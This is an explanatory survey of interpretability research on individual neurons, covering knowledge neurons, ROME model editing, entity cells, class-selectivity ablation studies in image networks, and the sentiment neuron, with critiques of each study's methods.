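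Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about three in ten of each fact's neurons, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. This suggests that some of the neurons serve the relation. Each fact can't have its own exclusive set of neurons in any case, because at an average of 4.13 per fact that would take about 115,000 neurons, and the model has 36,864.

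Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. Average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. The two sets differ both in whether the sentence contains the object and in the kind of word that is missing. For a fact about a capital, the missing word is a city in the first set and could be anything in the second. Sentences about the capitals of other countries would have been a stricter control.

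"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tried to change individual facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the output weights of the neurons associated with each fact, then adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when random neurons were edited. Erasing whole relations was more successful. Zeroing the output weights of 20 neurons associated with places of birth roughly doubled the model's perplexity on that relation, while its perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1 per cent. The erasure result is good evidence that a small group of neurons matters to one kind of fact, but it provides little evidence about individual facts.

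### The same search applied to grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to a grammatical pattern rather than a fact, namely the agreement between words such as "these" and the nouns that follow them. In BERT, the search identified two neurons. One appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the other for most nouns paired with "this" or "that".

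Zeroing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with plural words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is more common with plural nouns but is grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together and doesn't encode a rule of grammar. The effect was also small. Suppressing the neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2 per cent of sentences.

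By the table's standards, this neuron helps to express plurals. The search selected the grammar neurons by the same criteria as the neurons for facts, and found them in the same top layers, so meeting those criteria can't show that a neuron stores a fact. A defender of knowledge neurons could still argue that a layer has room for both grammar and facts, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

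### Rewriting a whole layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, agreed that feed-forward layers store facts but did not assign them to single neurons. They used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and then restored one internal vector at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did.

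Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a feed-forward layer's second matrix W as a linear associative memory. Let k list the activations of all the neurons in the layer, so that the layer outputs Wk. Confusingly, Meng and colleagues call this whole list a key and the layer's whole output a value, whereas in the account by Geva and colleagues every neuron has its own key and value. An edit takes three steps:

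1. Average the layer's activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random lead-ins. Call the result k\*.
2. Search by gradient descent for an output v\* that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing its idea of what kind of thing the subject is.
3. Change the matrix so that k\* now produces v\*, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

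C records how the neurons' activations vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is rank-one, meaning that it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this property can help identify which layer someone has edited.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, C can be ignored, and k\* = (0.6, 0.8). Let d be the desired output minus the current one. The edit adds 0.6d to the first neuron's output weights and 0.8d to the second's. When the subject activates the neurons at 0.6 and 0.8, they contribute an extra 0.36d and 0.64d, which add up to d. Neither neuron holds the new fact by itself. An input that activates only the first neuron, at 1, gets an unwanted 0.6d, a side effect that C is meant to limit. In GPT-2 XL, the edit is spread over a layer of 6,400 neurons.

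Meng and colleagues tested edits to GPT-2 on 7,500 invented facts, measuring how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The rate was 22.2 per cent before any edit, 28.7 per cent after an edit to knowledge neurons and 100 per cent after ROME. ROME also scored 96.4 per cent on paraphrases. The knowledge-neuron edits hardly worked, though the method was made for BERT and may have been less effective on GPT-2 for that reason.

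ROME's edit works through the combined activity of a layer, so its success doesn't show that single units store facts. Its success is also weak evidence that the layer held the old fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of language model, points out that any linear transformation can count as an associative memory. Since the search for v\* continues until the model gives the new answer, it might well succeed in a layer that had nothing to do with the old answer.

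### What a successful edit shows

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this possibility on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, causal tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editors normally change. Yet ROME achieved at least 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in every layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, the usual choice, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

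Those percentages exaggerate the contrast a little. Nearly all the edits succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the failure of edits to the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another model and other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, where the original location ought to matter most, and tracing was still nearly useless as a guide to where to edit.

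Meng and colleagues had reported that their edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, where tracing effects were also largest on average. This is compatible with the finding of Hase and colleagues, because tracing may identify a good region for editing facts in general without indicating where to edit a particular fact. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the importance of the subject's last token. They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

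The same reasoning applies to knowledge neurons. Adding eight times a new answer's vector to a neuron's value vector shows that editing the neuron can change the output, but it doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

Niu and colleagues argued that the editing method ROME changes associations between words more than it changes knowledge. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that a person with a toothache should see a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they edited it to say that Canada's capital is Rome, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The edits were much less successful on synonyms and reversed questions than on the edited statements.

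The toothache example is the more damaging of the two. Rome really is the capital of Italy, so an edited model that stored Rome as the capital of both countries could give the same answer. Meng and colleagues had also acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction and that changing both takes two edits, which is what we would expect from a key-value memory. The failure on a synonym is harder to explain this way, because the question still goes from the complaint to the person who treats it.

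### An attempt to trace factual recall neuron by neuron

Editing a model can show where a change works, but researchers have to follow the computation to learn how the model normally retrieves a fact. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) traced how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, and several feed-forward layers then turn the name into a vector from which a linear readout can recover the sport.

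The researchers reduced the process to five feed-forward layers that gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes, compared with about a third for guessing. They could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer, and said they had mostly failed to explain how the layers do it.

Nanda and colleagues think there may be little to explain. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a model has to memorise the pair, and this need not involve any meaningful intermediate steps. Facts about athletes also suit superposition, as two-word phrases do, because no two of them occur at the same token. Although the researchers studied one narrow kind of fact and could not rule out a structure they had missed, they looked for neurons that explain recall and found none.

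Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) report in *Summing Up The Facts* that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. If so, a neuron could have a clear role in recalling a fact while holding only part of what the model needs.

### The last layer of GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in the preprint *Darkness Visible*, denies that knowledge neurons store anything, at least in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2's smallest version. He assigns readable roles to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, such as promoting very common words, suppressing wrong candidates or detecting paragraph boundaries. He describes these 27 as routing neurons, which adjust a prediction that earlier layers have largely made. Roughly 3,040 others carry content in a form too entangled to read one neuron at a time.

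Balogh then applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to this layer with 20 factual prompts. Eight of the routing neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring neurons for at least 16 of the prompts. If the highest-scoring neurons stored facts, they should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. When he set the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8 percentage points.

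That increase is puzzling because removing a neuron with a high positive score, by definition, lowers the answer's probability. Removing 20 together could have the opposite effect if they interact strongly, or the ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores. The overlap between prompts contrasts with BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no neurons after filtering across paraphrases.

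The preprint has a single author, covers one layer of a small, old model, and uses very few prompts for this test. The last layer is also an unlikely place to find stored facts if models retrieve them in earlier layers, as both causal tracing and the work on athletes suggest. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts. His results are a reason to check whether the neurons an attribution method finds for one fact also turn up for unrelated facts.

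### Neurons for people and places

Other researchers still find knowledge neurons useful. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues used them to track which facts a model recalls at each step of a reasoning task. They found that models sometimes take shortcuts instead of recalling the relevant facts, and that strengthening recall improves the reasoning. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports that suppressing the neurons it identifies affects the target knowledge more than suppressing those found by an earlier method, but also disturbs other knowledge more. These results support a causal role for the neurons, but they could play that role either by storing a fact or by helping to express it.

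The strongest recent evidence for single neurons concerns the subjects of facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for what they call entity cells, each tied to one person, place or work. They took 200 popular names and put each into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured every feed-forward neuron's activation z, expressed as its distance from its average on ordinary prompts, and ranked the neurons by

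score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the name regardless of what the phrase asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 per cent of the names.

To test the neurons, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by negative numbers. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X a vector averaged over many names, and switched on the original name's neurons. The model's five most likely words included the right answer for 63.3 per cent of the 109 questions that it could answer with the real name. With the average vector alone, or with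 another name's neurons, the figure was 1.8 per cent. For most of the names that worked, a single neuron was enough.

Both interventions are stronger than ordinary ablation. Multiplying by −3 makes the neuron subtract three times what it normally adds, so the damage doesn't prove that simply removing the neuron would harm the model. In the test with X, Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each name from a range that went up to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from the average. They acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

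It is also uncertain whether the neurons stand for entities or for words. The same Obama neuron ranked first for most misspellings of his name, and the same Paris neuron ranked first for the city's name in several scripts, which suggests that they stand for entities. But the published list gives one neuron for both Troy and Helen of Troy, one for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name, so these neurons may be responding to the word.

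Even on the favourable reading, these neurons don't store individual facts. The Obama neuron affects questions about him in general, so it behaves like the handle for a concept that Hinton and colleagues described, and other parts of the model may hold the facts themselves. This also makes the neuron easier to reconcile with the failure to find neurons for athletes' sports, because a large model might have one neuron for recognising each of its most familiar subjects while the facts about them are spread over many others.

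The result is much weaker outside the Qwen family. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and only 5 of those 40 could restore the model's answers. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 could, but suppressing a neuron also damaged recall of the person used as a control.

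## The debate over removing single units

Yona and colleagues suppressed their entity cells with negative multipliers, but ordinary ablation, which removes a unit, is a fairer test of whether a model depends on it. In 2018 a group at DeepMind ablated units in image classifiers and found that removing the most selective ones did no more damage than removing others. If that is right, the units that are easiest to label might reveal little about how a network works. Other researchers replied that the group had measured the wrong kind of damage.

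### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. For each class of image, they took a unit's average activation over all the test images of that class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

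A unit whose activation averages 0.9 for its best class and 0.3 for the rest scores (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit has the same average for every class, and 1 if it is active for only one class. For a channel, the researchers first averaged the whole activation map.

The index measures selectivity for classes, the categories that the network has to output, and can understate selectivity for broader categories. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, has four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for every vehicle and 0 for every animal. Its average output is 1 for its best class and 3/9 across the other nine, so it also scores 0.5, although it detects vehicles perfectly. A perfect animal detector would score only 0.29.

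Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class in general. The results were similar. They also noted that they had not measured selectivity for features other than classes.

### Networks that memorise

Their first experiments tested how much networks depend on individual units of any kind. They shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and no general rule could help. The networks still learned the wrong labels by memorising them. The researchers then removed more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on correct labels.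 They were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once, which disturbs the network along directions that don't match single units.

Morcos and colleagues explained this in terms of capacity. A network that memorises has to store the cases separately, which uses more of its capacity than representing them with a general rule. Random damage is therefore more likely to hit something the network needs.

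Networks trained on correct labels differed in the same way. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, resistance to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.)

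Dropout protected the networks against ablation only up to the fraction of units that it had switched off during training. The researchers suggest that a memorising network can withstand dropout by keeping just enough copies of what it has stored. Batch normalisation also made networks more robust to ablation. It lowered the average selectivity of their units, although each unit carried more information about the classes overall. The drop in selectivity raised the question of whether highly selective units are useful at all.

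### Selectivity and overall damage

To test whether more selective units matter more, the group removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the rise in error was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had little effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

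The negative figure for CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Combining the layers may also have made the figure more negative. Early layers were less selective on average, and removing their units did more harm, so in a comparison between an early unit and a late one, the less selective unit would usually be the one whose removal did more damage, whatever the pattern within each layer.

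The researchers set ablated units to zero. Mean ablation, which fixes a unit at its average activation, was significantly more damaging in the CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because a selective channel with a ReLU is often at zero anyway. Fixing it at its mean would send later layers a weak signal that its pattern is present in every image.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may harm a network's performance. They added that methods for analysing such units, including feature visualisation, may be misleading.

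### Damage to single classes

Members of the Network Dissection group replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Zhou, Sun and their co-authors trained AlexNet and a small ResNet on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and on the 365 scene classes in Places. They ablated one unit at a time and recorded the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop for any single class.

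Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over ten points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

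Simple arithmetic reconciles the two sets of results. If every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the separate classes. Suppose that removing a unit costs 20 points on 2 of 1,000 classes and nothing on the rest. Overall accuracy then falls by

(2 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.04 points

That is 20 extra errors in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. Even if the network misclassified every image in both classes, overall accuracy could fall by at most 0.2 points. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by one point on every class, overall accuracy would also fall by one point, although the effect on any one class would be hard to notice.

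Judging units by how much their removal reduces overall accuracy makes those that help a little with every class look more important. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing unselective ones, but they also found that removing selective units reduced accuracy more on the worst-affected class.

Averaging over classes hides less of the damage in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each. A loss of 20 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, which is easy to detect. Both correlations that Morcos and colleagues reported come from these datasets. Averaging can't fully explain why many selective units in the MNIST network mattered so little. The other units may have carried enough of the same information to make up for the removed ones.

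The size of the layer affects how likely removing one unit is to harm the network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on MNIST with only 20 units in its first hidden layer, compared with 128 in the network that Morcos and colleagues used for this test. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and the network could no longer recognise most examples of 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, and removing any of three other units had a similarly small effect.

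Unit 19 in the same layer mainly affected the digit 1, and removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Meyes and colleagues observed that this unit is easy to interpret but no more important than others. However, removing a unit that mainly affects one digit out of ten could hardly lower overall accuracy much more than that, even if the network could no longer recognize the digit at all. By the measure Zhou and colleagues preferred, unit 19 would rank among the important ones.

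### Units compared with random directions

When researchers remove a unit and look for the class whose accuracy drops most, they may find a large drop by chance. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so each additional mistake lowers a class's accuracy by 2 points, and the largest drop is picked from 1,000 classes.

Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activations at random, as in Network Dissection, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the result back. They then looked for the worst-affected class in the same way. Removing a unit did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction did, so chance alone does not explain the result. Removing a unit also did more damage to overall accuracy, but the difference was tiny.

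As in the original rotation test, a random direction is a weak comparison, because removing it does a little damage to many classes. The comparison shows that information about particular classes is more concentrated in units than in random directions. But removing a direction chosen because it represents beds might damage the classification of bedrooms more than removing unit 115 does.

The researchers also tested whether they could predict which class a unit's removal would damage most. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet, each started from different random weights, and tested it on units from two more. Using each unit's overlap scores with labelled concepts, it picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7 per cent of the units. Class selectivity did about as well, at 38.1 per cent. Random guessing would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time. What a unit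 responds to therefore helps predict which class its removal damages most, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

Training methods can change how concentrated this information is. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one of them did much less damage to the class it affected most. The layer also had fewer interpretable units, and the network's accuracy was 2 per cent lower. In the layer before it, which had no dropout, removing a unit did more damage than before.

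### Keeping only the units that matter for one scene

If a few units matter most for a class, researchers can remove those units, or remove all the others to see whether the few are enough. Bau and colleagues (2020) did both with the scene-trained VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of ski resorts in the training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new images. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

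| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming the right scene out of 365 (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives equal weight to accepting ski resorts and rejecting other scenes, so a network that always rejects would score 50 per cent. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 per cent would mean it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts, and 53.5 per cent would mean it recognises about 7 per cent. Its ability to name scenes in general barely changes.

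With only the 20 most important units left, the network can still distinguish ski resorts from other scenes almost as well as before, although it classifies hardly any scenes correctly. So in this layer, those 20 units are necessary and nearly sufficient for the distinction. Results were similar across all 365 classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced the score for distinguishing that class from other scenes to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points.

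These results concern groups of 20 units, and most of the units in a group may matter little individually. Some damage was also to be expected, because the researchers chose the units by their effect. They ranked the units on one set of images and tested them on another, so the damage was not specific to the ranking images.

The important units often mattered for more than one class. Units among the four most important for many classes matched labelled concepts more closely than units that mattered for one class or none. This makes sense if the network recognises scenes by the objects in them, since snow and trees appear in many kinds of scene. It also supports the caveat that Morcos and colleagues attached to their own work. A snow unit might have only a moderate class selectivity index because several kinds of scene activate it, even though it has a clear meaning and the network depends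 on it.

Bau and colleagues found further support without removing any units. An adversarial attack changes an image so slightly that people see no difference, but the network misclassifies it. When the researchers altered a photograph of a ski resort to make the network classify it as a bedroom, activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that had proved important for the original class or the false one in the ablation tests.

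### Removing trees and adding doors

When researchers remove a unit from an image generator, they can see the effect in the picture. *GAN Dissection* (2018) introduced this approach for generative adversarial networks (GANs). The generator in a GAN learns to turn a list of random numbers into a picture that resembles its training photographs. Its units can't detect a tree in the picture, because the picture doesn't exist yet. If a unit is active where a tree later appears, it may help draw the tree, or it may just be active at the same time as the units that do.

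The 2020 study tested this with a generator trained on photographs of churches. Bau and colleagues found the 20 units in one layer whose activity overlapped most with trees in the generated pictures, and set them to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

This is stronger evidence for the labels than the ski-resort result, because the researchers picked the units by what they seemed to represent, not by the effect of removing them. The label "tree" predicted that effect, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units also draw trees. In a generator trained on kitchens, one unit's peak activation indicated with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, yet the generator often drew large windows without activating that unit.

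Bau and colleagues could also add objects, within limits. When they fixed 20 door units at a high activation at one place in a church picture, the generator usually drew a door whose size and style suited the building. Doors were easiest to add where there was already a window, and nearly impossible to add in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the door units therefore depends on the activity of other units, and later layers produce a door only if the surroundings fit.

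### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests a network that developed with the unit in place. It can't show whether the network would have learned just as well without units of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added the average selectivity of the units to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

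A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at every setting and excluded the output layer, since its units have to be selective.

One of the networks was an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Without the penalty, its units had an average selectivity of 0.35, and its accuracy was 51.6 per cent. With α at −1, average selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 with no significant change in accuracy from the original level. Accuracy dropped below that level only when selectivity fell below about 0.10.

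Reducing selectivity did not improve networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it did little harm. A 20-layer ResNet lost no accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and lost 2 points when it was reduced by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward significantly lowered the accuracy of the Tiny ImageNet network, and the largest reduced it to about 25 per cent.

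A network might reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of them. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the networks' activations using a measure that ignores rotation, and found that penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other. They also searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. In most layers, that maximum fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty had not simply moved the selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so the selectivity there may well have moved from single units to combinations while staying available to the output layer.

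These results are good evidence that image classifiers need less class selectivity than they normally develop, but weaker evidence about selectivity for other features. A perfect animal detector on CIFAR-10 scores 0.29 for class selectivity, above the average of 0.22 for the ordinary 20-layer ResNet. A large reduction in average selectivity would probably weaken such detectors, but a network with a low average could still have many units that distinguish broad groups of classes. Leavitt and Morcos mention earlier work by Ukita in which ablating units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than ablating less selective ones, the opposite of the usual finding for class selectivity.

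### Selectivity at the start of training

If networks don't need so many class-selective units, it is odd that training produces them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in a 50-layer ResNet from the start of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell over the next three to five epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

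In two of the three early and middle groups of layers, removing the most selective units did more damage during the first epochs than later in training. Even then, it did less damage than removing the same number of units at random. In the last group of layers, however, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. This partly agrees with Morcos and colleagues, who found that more selective units tended to be less important, mainly in early layers.

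Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty, with α at −20, to the early and middle layers. When they applied it from the start, accuracy suffered for as long as the penalty lasted, but when they waited until after the first epoch, the network did about as well as one without a penalty. They concluded that the selective units in a trained network's early and middle layers are left over from a brief period when they helped the network learn.

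The finding doesn't contradict the earlier work, in which a milder penalty from the start improved accuracy. With α at −1, Ranadive and colleagues saw little difference. When they removed the strong penalty after four epochs, the network had recovered by epoch 20. Selectivity in the first epoch is therefore not essential to the network's final accuracy.

The network may also have suffered from the penalty itself rather than from a lack of selective units, because the penalty competes with the ordinary training signal when the network has learned almost nothing. Rewarding selectivity during the same period also hurt accuracy. The researchers speculate that the early network behaves almost like a linear one, so later layers can reuse crude class-selective features from earlier layers as a shortcut. In support, they found that early and late layers had unusually similar activations at the start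 of training. They tested only ResNets.

### Three separate questions

The two sides often answer different questions, and evidence on one question does not settle the others. The questions are whether a trained network depends on a unit, whether training needs units of that kind, and whether the unit has a meaning people can state.

Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units may be misleading, because removing such units does no special damage to overall performance. This follows only if a unit must matter to overall performance to help explain how the network works. The bed unit is a counterexample, because it hardly affects overall accuracy but helps explain how the network recognises bedrooms. Their evidence does support the narrower warning that someone who explains a network through its most selective units may be leaving out the units that matter most to its overall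 accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also went beyond their evidence when they concluded that interpreting individual units is "necessary and meaningful". The damage to particular classes from removing a unit shows that the rest of the network does not fully replace what the unit provides. It doesn't show that the unit's label is accurate, since removing a unit without a clear meaning could do just as much damage. It also doesn't show that units are necessary for interpretation, because a different set of directions might explain the same damage better.

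The training experiments also don't rule out that ordinary networks use their selective units. They show that a network trained without selective units can classify images well, but such a network may have learned to spread across many units the work that selective units do in an ordinary network.

In a separate position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) proposed a test that would connect the questions more closely. Researchers would ablate units selective for a particular feature, such as curves, and predict that accuracy falls most on images that contain it, in proportion to how selective each unit is. They would then ablate directions that combine several units but are selective for the same feature. If this reduced accuracy more, the network would depend more on the combination than on the individual units. Zhou and colleagues had done something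 like the first half of this test, but they compared units only with random directions. Leavitt and Morcos praise *GAN Dissection* for predicting the effect of changing particular units instead of merely showing that they exist.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text step by step and carries a memory forward, to predict reviews one byte at a time, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. At the end of film reviews, one of the network's 4,096 units had mostly high or mostly low values, depending on whether the reviewer liked the film. Setting a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

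Radford and colleagues took the small difference of 0.58 points to suggest that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. But the other units could hold the same information. If a room has two identical thermometers, reading the second adds no information, even though either one would be enough.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that removing the sentiment neuron made little difference to how well a classifier could detect sentiment, and sometimes improved the results. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment neuron. The unit is therefore enough for fairly accurate classification, but it isn't necessary.

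Neither result shows whether the original network depends on the unit to predict text. Both rely on a separate classifier that takes the network's activations as input, so they measure what information that classifier can extract. To find out whether the network uses the unit, researchers have to change the unit's activation while the network is predicting and see how its output changes.

The label "sentiment" may also be slightly too broad. Radford and colleagues described the unit as tracking the sentiment of the text as the network reads it. Donnelly and Roegiest found that the network's final state, which includes this unit, is especially sensitive to the end of the text, according to a summary published by Kira Systems, where they worked. The unit's last value might therefore reflect a review's closing sentences more than the review as a whole, and it could be misleading when a reviewer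 praises a film at length but ends with a complaint.

Later work on language models suggests how one unit can be so informative yet so easy to replace. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, across a range of models, a single direction captures most of the information about whether a text is positive or negative, and that intervening on it changes the models' behaviour. If the recurrent network has a similar direction, the sentiment neuron could lie close to it while many other units each contribute a little. Either that neuron alone or the sum of a hundred weaker units would then predict sentiment well.

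## Redundancy and the removal of units in groups

Removing the sentiment neuron hardly affected a classifier, although the neuron carries a lot of information. If removing a unit changes nothing, the network may not be using it, but there are other explanations. Suppose unit A seems to support the right answer and unit B, in a later layer, is also involved.

| How A and B are related | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | B's activation once A is gone |
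|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is idle and B does the work | no change | answer lost | answer lost | unchanged |
| A and B are duplicates, and one is enough | no change | no change | answer lost | unchanged |
| B compensates, and is active only if A's signal is missing | no change | no change | answer lost | rises |
| B cancels whatever A adds | no change | answer's score rises | no change | falls |

Removing A alone gives the same result in all four cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart only by removing B as well or by watching how B responds, and in a real network they don't know which unit is B. One feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which makes over 100 million pairs. A backup may also consist of more than one neuron.

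### Removing more and more units

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argued that most networks have far more units than they need, so removing one at a time reveals little. They instead used cumulative ablation, in which they ranked the units by a measure such as how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, then removed them in that order while tracking accuracy. Their networks were small and fully connected (each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer).

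Two layers of their CIFAR-10 network show the difference between idle and duplicated units. The third hidden layer has 250 units, of which about 70 were active. The network did as well as before when the other 180 were removed, but could not classify at all without the active ones. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 units, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network lost its ability to classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. That layer holds much the same information several times over, so removing one of its units would probably have no measurable effect.

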